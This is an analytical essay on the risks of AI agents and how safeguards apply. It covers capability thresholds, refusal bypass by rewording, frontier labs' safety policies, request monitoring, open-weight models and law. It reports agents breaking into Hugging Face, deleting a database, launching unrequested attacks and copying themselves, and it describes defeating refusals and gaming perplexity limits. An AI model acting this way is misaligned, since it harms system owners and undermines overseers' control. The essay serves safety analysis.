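Besides adding a scaffold, people can improve a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. A developer can control who fine-tunes a model that it keeps on its own servers, but not who fine-tunes an open-weight model, so open-weight models need a wider safety margin.

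### A slope instead of a threshold

Ability rises gradually, although the word "threshold" suggests a sudden change. The rise can be steep on a long task, because small errors add up, but there is no point at which the model changes from safe to dangerous.

A developer can still draw a line by deciding how many successes would be too many. If $E^*$ is the highest acceptable number per year, the highest acceptable chance of success is

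$$p^* = \frac{E^*}{N\,m}$$

With 100 attempts a year and a limit of one success per decade, $p^*$ is 0.1%. For a far more destructive attack, the limit might be one success in a thousand years, and $p^*$ would be 0.001%. If only 10,000 people can use the model, the same limit gives a $p^*$ of 1%. A model can therefore be too dangerous for the public but acceptable for a small group, so a capability threshold depends partly on who has access.

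Small chances are very hard to measure. Each model in Fang and colleagues' experiment made 75 attempts. If the attempts were independent, 75 failures would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances of success above about 4%. A 4% chance would still mean four successful attacks a year in the example. Ruling out a chance above 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, which would cost roughly $10,600 at the experiment's $3.52 per run. A large developer could easily afford that, but designing enough realistic and varied tests is much harder.

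Testers can get an earlier warning by recording how far each attempt gets before it fails.

### Permissions and connected systems

In *The Agent Escaped. Who Left the Door Open?* (Caimito Agile Life, 2026), the software developer Stephan Schwab argues that people who talk about rogue AI overlook how much depends on the tools, logins and network connections somebody chose to give the model.

Schwab describes an assistant whose job is to summarise failed backups. Somebody gives it a general command tool on a diagnostics machine, which also holds a maintenance login. The assistant only needs to read some logs, but it can use that login to access an intermediate machine and, from there, run commands on a private database server. A tool that can only read logs would prevent this.

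This is right about accidents, and it fits the loss of Crane's database, where a token gave far more access than its job required. In deliberate misuse, though, the attacker decides what to connect, without the victim's agreement, and will give the agent every tool that might help.

A capable agent can also gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's research models broke into Hugging Face in July by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure. A strong model can get into a server through an obscure flaw that a weak model in practice couldn't exploit. Permissions therefore reliably limit an agent only if it can't break the software that enforces them, and that becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at finding flaws.

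### What the model is inclined to do

A model that can carry out an attack may refuse to. If the strong model in the example refuses 90% of requests for help with the attack, expected successes fall from 30 to 3, the same reduction as cutting the number of users by 90%.

Refusals are less reliable than inability, however, because the attacker can reword the request. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting past the refusal, at least one of ten wordings would succeed 65% of the time, and expected successes would rise back to almost 20. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account. Still, a refusal can be easy to get around. Broadley's agent refused to search a computer for a user's password, but it completed the task when he asked it instead to find information related to the user's email address.

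Inclinations matter even more when nobody intends any harm. If $r$ is the number of runs per person each year and $d$ is the chance that an agent takes a seriously harmful action that nobody requested, the formula needs a second term:

$$E = N\,m\,p + N\,r\,d$$

With ten million people, 100 runs each and a chance $d$ of one in 100 million per run, the second term adds 10 incidents a year. The share of people with bad intentions doesn't affect this term. The chance $d$ depends both on the model's ability, since an agent can't carry out an attack that is too hard for it, and on whether the model stays within its task. AISI's tests show that $d$ isn't zero for the strongest models, but they don't estimate it for ordinary use.

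The capability argument holds for scaffolds but does not fully explain the risk. Two equally capable models can have very different values of $d$, and an ordinary 60-line loop will run harmful commands from either.

### Many weak agents

An attacker can also make up for a model's low ability by running it many times. If each of the 100 ill-meaning people ran the weak model 1,000 times instead of once, with a 0.01% chance of success per run, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.01 to 10. At $1.76 per run, as in the earlier cost example, each person would spend $1,760.

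That figure is too high for most difficult attacks, because an agent that fails once, for example by misinterpreting a flaw, is likely to fail again in the same way. A thousand failed attempts may also alert the target. Repetition works better when each attempt has a different victim. A fraud that deceives one person in 10,000 can still be profitable if an agent contacts millions.

Groups of agents may also cause harm that no test of a single agent would reveal. Goemans and colleagues mention financial markets, where many agents reacting to one another could start a chain of failures. If most agents run on the same few models, one subtle flaw could affect all of them at once.

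There is little evidence so far that agents pass dangerous abilities to one another. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracked mentions of particular capabilities in communities of AI agents and found that they doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. Mentions of dual-use tools, which have both harmless and harmful uses, spread fastest. But the timing of mentions of risky capabilities could easily have been due to chance, and the study measured only what agents mentioned, not what they learned to do.

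Restricting scaffolds wouldn't help much here either, since a person who has one can run a thousand copies of it. Limits on accounts, spending or computing power are more likely to help, because they restrict how many copies a person can run.

### The dispute over publishing agent code

In 2023, some AI safety researchers thought even a simple agent might be too dangerous to publish. When a reader asked Broadley for a version that anyone could run, he replied that he had hesitated to release his code because he didn't want to "accidentally advance the frontier of language model agents". He was also unsure that withholding it achieved anything, because his methods were available elsewhere and he thought a programmer, or a non-programmer with help from ChatGPT, could easily reproduce them.

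One reader who replied to Broadley's post advised him to publish the tests but no state-of-the-art agent, which would give researchers most of the benefit. Another favoured publishing everything, because public information about agents was messy and misleading. A third objected to the idea that code is harmless if it is easy to reproduce. Ease of reproduction reduces both the benefits and the harms of publication, so it can't show which are larger.

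The unilateralist's curse is a risk when many people can each release something and one release is enough. The decision then falls to whoever is most optimistic about releasing it, even if most of the others are right to hold back.

Paul Christiano, who had encouraged ARC Evals to start testing agents, had already argued for more openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He thought neglecting agents would create "dry tinder". Companies were spending billions of dollars on models and perhaps only millions on agents, so a later burst of investment could bring sudden progress. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, when the easy improvements had run out, and that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much by then. On those figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day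 lost now ($0.5 \times 2 = 1$).

Christiano thought information about what models can do was more clearly worth sharing. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress, because developers and governments who underestimate AI won't prepare for it. ARC Evals was more cautious at the time, and published its results without transcripts or the details of its agents.

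Broadley worried about the pace of progress, which the expected-successes formula leaves out. In that formula, publishing his code would have changed almost nothing, because it hardly affected how many people could run an agent. But it could have done harm by helping developers raise $p$ sooner. In hindsight this seems unlikely for a basic loop around GPT-4, because Auto-GPT had already been public for months and most of the later improvement came from training the models. Broadley eventually released the agent as part of a set of tools from METR. He later co-wrote Wijk, Lin and colleagues' *RE-Bench*, in which METR compared agents with human experts at AI research.

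The advice to publish the tests and withhold the agent looks less safe than it did. Developers now train models on large numbers of tasks that a program can check, so a good set of automatic tests may help them more than another agent loop would. But people can also use such tests to warn the public about what models can do, so withholding them has a downside too.

Christiano's hopes for agents have partly held up. He expected agents to be relatively safe because they worked in steps that people could understand, and he thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid plans that people would find unacceptable. A commenter on his post predicted instead that developers would train models on whole tasks with reinforcement learning, so that they would "internalize agentic computation". Much of the progress since has come from that kind of training. Agents' commands are still readable, but the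 unrequested attacks of 2026 show that a model can choose harmful ones.

The old worry still makes sense for some kinds of code. A scaffold tuned to find and exploit flaws, or a set of prompts that reliably gets around refusals, could make a model that is near a dangerous level more likely to succeed. Alfour describes a dilemma for testers who build such tools. If they don't try hard enough, their results create false confidence, but if they try hard and publish their methods, they help everyone else get more out of the model. Testers can avoid much of this problem by publishing their scores and keeping the most effective attack methods private, although outsiders then can't fully check the results.

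## Where can safeguards act when anyone can build the scaffold?

While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can delay its release, choose its users, and block or monitor their requests. These controls work however easy scaffolds are to write, because every scaffold has to send its requests to those servers. They mostly fail once someone publishes or steals the parameters, and they depend on the developer recognising a dangerous ability in time.

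### Three policies compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, and capability thresholds are one of the elements that the policies share. Three of the most important are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025. All three also cover biological and chemical weapons, but these are the thresholds that matter most for an agent with a terminal:

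| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | High and Critical levels | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or has doubled the pace of progress | High and Critical levels | AI has substantially sped up progress, or could replace any Google team that improves AI |
| Autonomy | AI with wide access could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | No levels, only research categories | AI is stealthy enough that Google can't rule out a loss of human control |

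OpenAI's research categories include hiding abilities, evading safeguards, self-copying and resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

The companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it requires such safeguards during development too. Google releases a model only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. It also recommends levels of protection against theft of the model's parameters, with the strictest for AI that could replace its research teams. Anthropic lists measures it plans to take alone and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry.

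Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to organisations that secure important software, even though its policy has no hacking threshold. Evidently, a developer can restrict a model without a threshold that requires it.

OpenAI's Critical level for hacking had its first real test in August 2026. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or attack such targets in new ways when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra reaches this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

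OpenAI seems to have worked out much of its response as it went. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what the Critical level would require. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reports that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because of both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. It also says that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and promises to revise the framework. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

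### Allowing for better scaffolds

Of the three policies, Google's deals most directly with elicitation. Google aims to test models with suitable scaffolds and extra computation, so the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. It warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and concludes that tests should err on the side of caution. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, and considers possible later improvements when judging the remaining risk.

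OpenAI assumes a scaffold when it writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but its rules for risk reports set no standard for the scaffolds used in testing.

The largest scaffold gains on record give a rough idea of how large a tester's safety margin should be. In one case, Claude Code multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of success on CORE-Bench by almost five. Suppose a developer considers a 30% success rate at some attack too dangerous. The odds are then 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A fifth of that is 0.086, which corresponds to a success rate of about 8%, so the developer should act when its own scaffold reaches that rate. Even this margin could be far too small if the test scaffold lacks an essential tool.

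Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a company has left a large enough margin. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's policy, welcomes the latest changes but criticises the policy's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

### Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research. Under its policy, the company can declare this if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause.

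Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which training computation and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold ($9^2 = 81$). If computation still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold. That used to take three years ($3^3 = 27$), so research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast to double the overall rate.

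*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Research needs both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, by a factor $\ell$, research speeds up by $g = \sqrt{\ell}$, so $\ell = g^2$. A two- to threefold speed-up in research would need four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

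Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but this is weak support. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier METR research found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks examining internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

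Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$). That would still be a very large effect, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require AI to be the only cause.

These numbers don't clearly show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold of exactly two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows that the company's account changed between versions of the prospectus for its share sale. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It did not say which future models it meant or how much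 acceleration it expects.

Counting expectations makes sense because a benchmark score rises only after the research that produced the model is finished, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97. METR nevertheless agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

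The drawback is that outsiders can't check an unpublished forecast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation but wants Congress to see the full report.

### What happens after the threshold

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop, but the policy commits it to logging all critical AI development, using AI to search those logs for threats, testing its models for harmful tendencies, and researching much stronger security. Anthropic must also get an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a model that has crossed the threshold. The review requirement may not apply yet, because Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its latest model at the time,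 has crossed the threshold.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy were stricter, with Anthropic promising to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

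Critics doubt that much restraint remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that its main business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but nearly every company in a race can make it, so it gives all of them a reason to continue. OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a leading developer can stop some training by itself, at least briefly.

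### Can a test of the bare model predict an agent?

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants to use perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI has not proposed an exact figure.

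Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Measuring it takes little compute and needs no scaffold, so a careless tester can't make the model look weak by building a poor scaffold.

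Developers could game such a limit, though, by making a model's probabilities less accurate. This raises its perplexity but doesn't necessarily change which token it ranks first, so the model could look weaker than it is.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of how capable an agent is, because much of an agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards completing tasks rather than predicting ordinary text accurately. An agent could improve a lot through this training while the model's perplexity hardly changed, so a limit on perplexity alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

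A simple example shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose an agent writes 25,000 tokens over 50 steps, and one token in each step decides whether the step succeeds. Further training raises the probability of the right choice at those 50 points from 90% to 99% and changes nothing else. The chance of completing the task rises from 0.5% ($0.9^{50}$) to 61% ($0.99^{50}$). Measured on the text of a successful run, perplexity falls by only 0.02%, because

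$$\frac{50 \times \ln(0.99/0.9)}{25{,}000} \approx 0.0002$$

Real training changes a model's predictions for many tokens at once, and models that predict text much better tend to be more capable in general. Perplexity could therefore help track broad progress between generations of models. But it can't show whether an agent can break into a server, so any limit meant to control agents also needs tests of agents.

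### Vetted users and monitored requests

OpenAI released Astra broadly but restricted its most dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix security flaws. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals is meant to reduce the same problem.

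A model provider is in a good position to monitor an agent because it receives the whole conversation at each step, including the output of earlier commands. It also sees each new command before the user's shell can run it. But it can't see what a program does after the agent starts it, and an attacker can split a job across several accounts.

The text also doesn't show whether the user has permission to test a system. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 exploited this by posing as security testers. Identity checks can supply some of the missing information, such as whether a customer works for a security firm, and they let a provider hold a known customer responsible.

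Monitoring has to pick out a few attacks from a huge number of harmless runs. In the earlier example, ten million people each ran agents 100 times a year, and 100 attackers each tried once. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It would flag 99 attacks and about a million harmless runs. If a more careful second check cleared 99.9% of those false alarms without missing an attack, about 1,000 would remain, and roughly one flag in eleven would be real.

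OpenAI's internal monitoring works in stages for a similar reason. Lightweight detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the commands, the reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. If a provider raised its prices by the same proportion, the fifty-step run that cost $1.76 would cost about 35 cents more, which few users would notice.

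Speed is harder to achieve. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and its teams then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent deleted Crane's database in nine seconds. Monitoring with up to an hour's delay can interrupt a long intrusion, but only an automatic block can prevent a single destructive command.

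Controls on customers also don't cover a developer's own agents. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the models involved were running internally. The company now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, including during training and testing.

### When the parameters are public

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware. The best open-weight models come mainly from China and are some months behind the strongest closed ones, though the size of the gap depends on the test. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matches Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, but that test is now too easy to separate the best models, so the result probably understates the gap on harder work.

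Even a short delay matters while agents are improving quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months and open-weight models follow the same path $L$ months later, the leading models' horizon is longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/3.6}$$

With a three-month lag, the leading models could do tasks 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model could. With a six-month lag the ratio is 3.2, so when the leading models can do 40-hour tasks, the best open-weight model would manage tasks of about 13 hours. But with the same six-month lag, an ability first seen in a restricted model in December would be available to everyone by June. The restriction would help only if defenders used those six months to fix flaws.

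A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model because it doesn't control the copies. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. Google also warns that people with the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. Before releasing a model, the developer therefore has to allow for every scaffold and every kind of further training that people may try later. A developer that discovers a dangerous use of a closed model can still add a block the next day.

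One permissive release can also weaken other developers' safeguards. When Google judges how much risk a release would add, it considers whether similar models with weaker protections are already public. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Withholding a closed model achieves less when an equally capable open one exists, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one effectively sets the standard. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when a decision to proceed relies heavily on such a comparison.

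Safeguards can also act on hardware, because the largest open-weight models need powerful machines that most people would have to rent. Companies that rent them out could check their customers and investigate suspicious use. This is much less effective for small models. The version of Qwen that copied itself in Palisade's test ran on a single graphics processor.

### What the law requires

Some of these voluntary practices have become legal duties. According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act build on companies' safety policies.

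The EU's rules address scaffolds most directly. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to test it with scaffolds and tools like those it will be used with. They also agree to leave a safety margin for abilities their tests miss and for later improvements. The developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable, subject to oversight by the EU's AI Office.

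California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they test for catastrophic abilities and manage risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause mass casualties or over a billion dollars of damage. But it doesn't specify which scaffolds developers must test or set a level of ability at which they must withhold a model.

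SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a scale that only a few companies can afford. Someone who writes a 60-line loop around such a model has no duties under SB 53, although using the resulting agent to break into a computer is still a crime.
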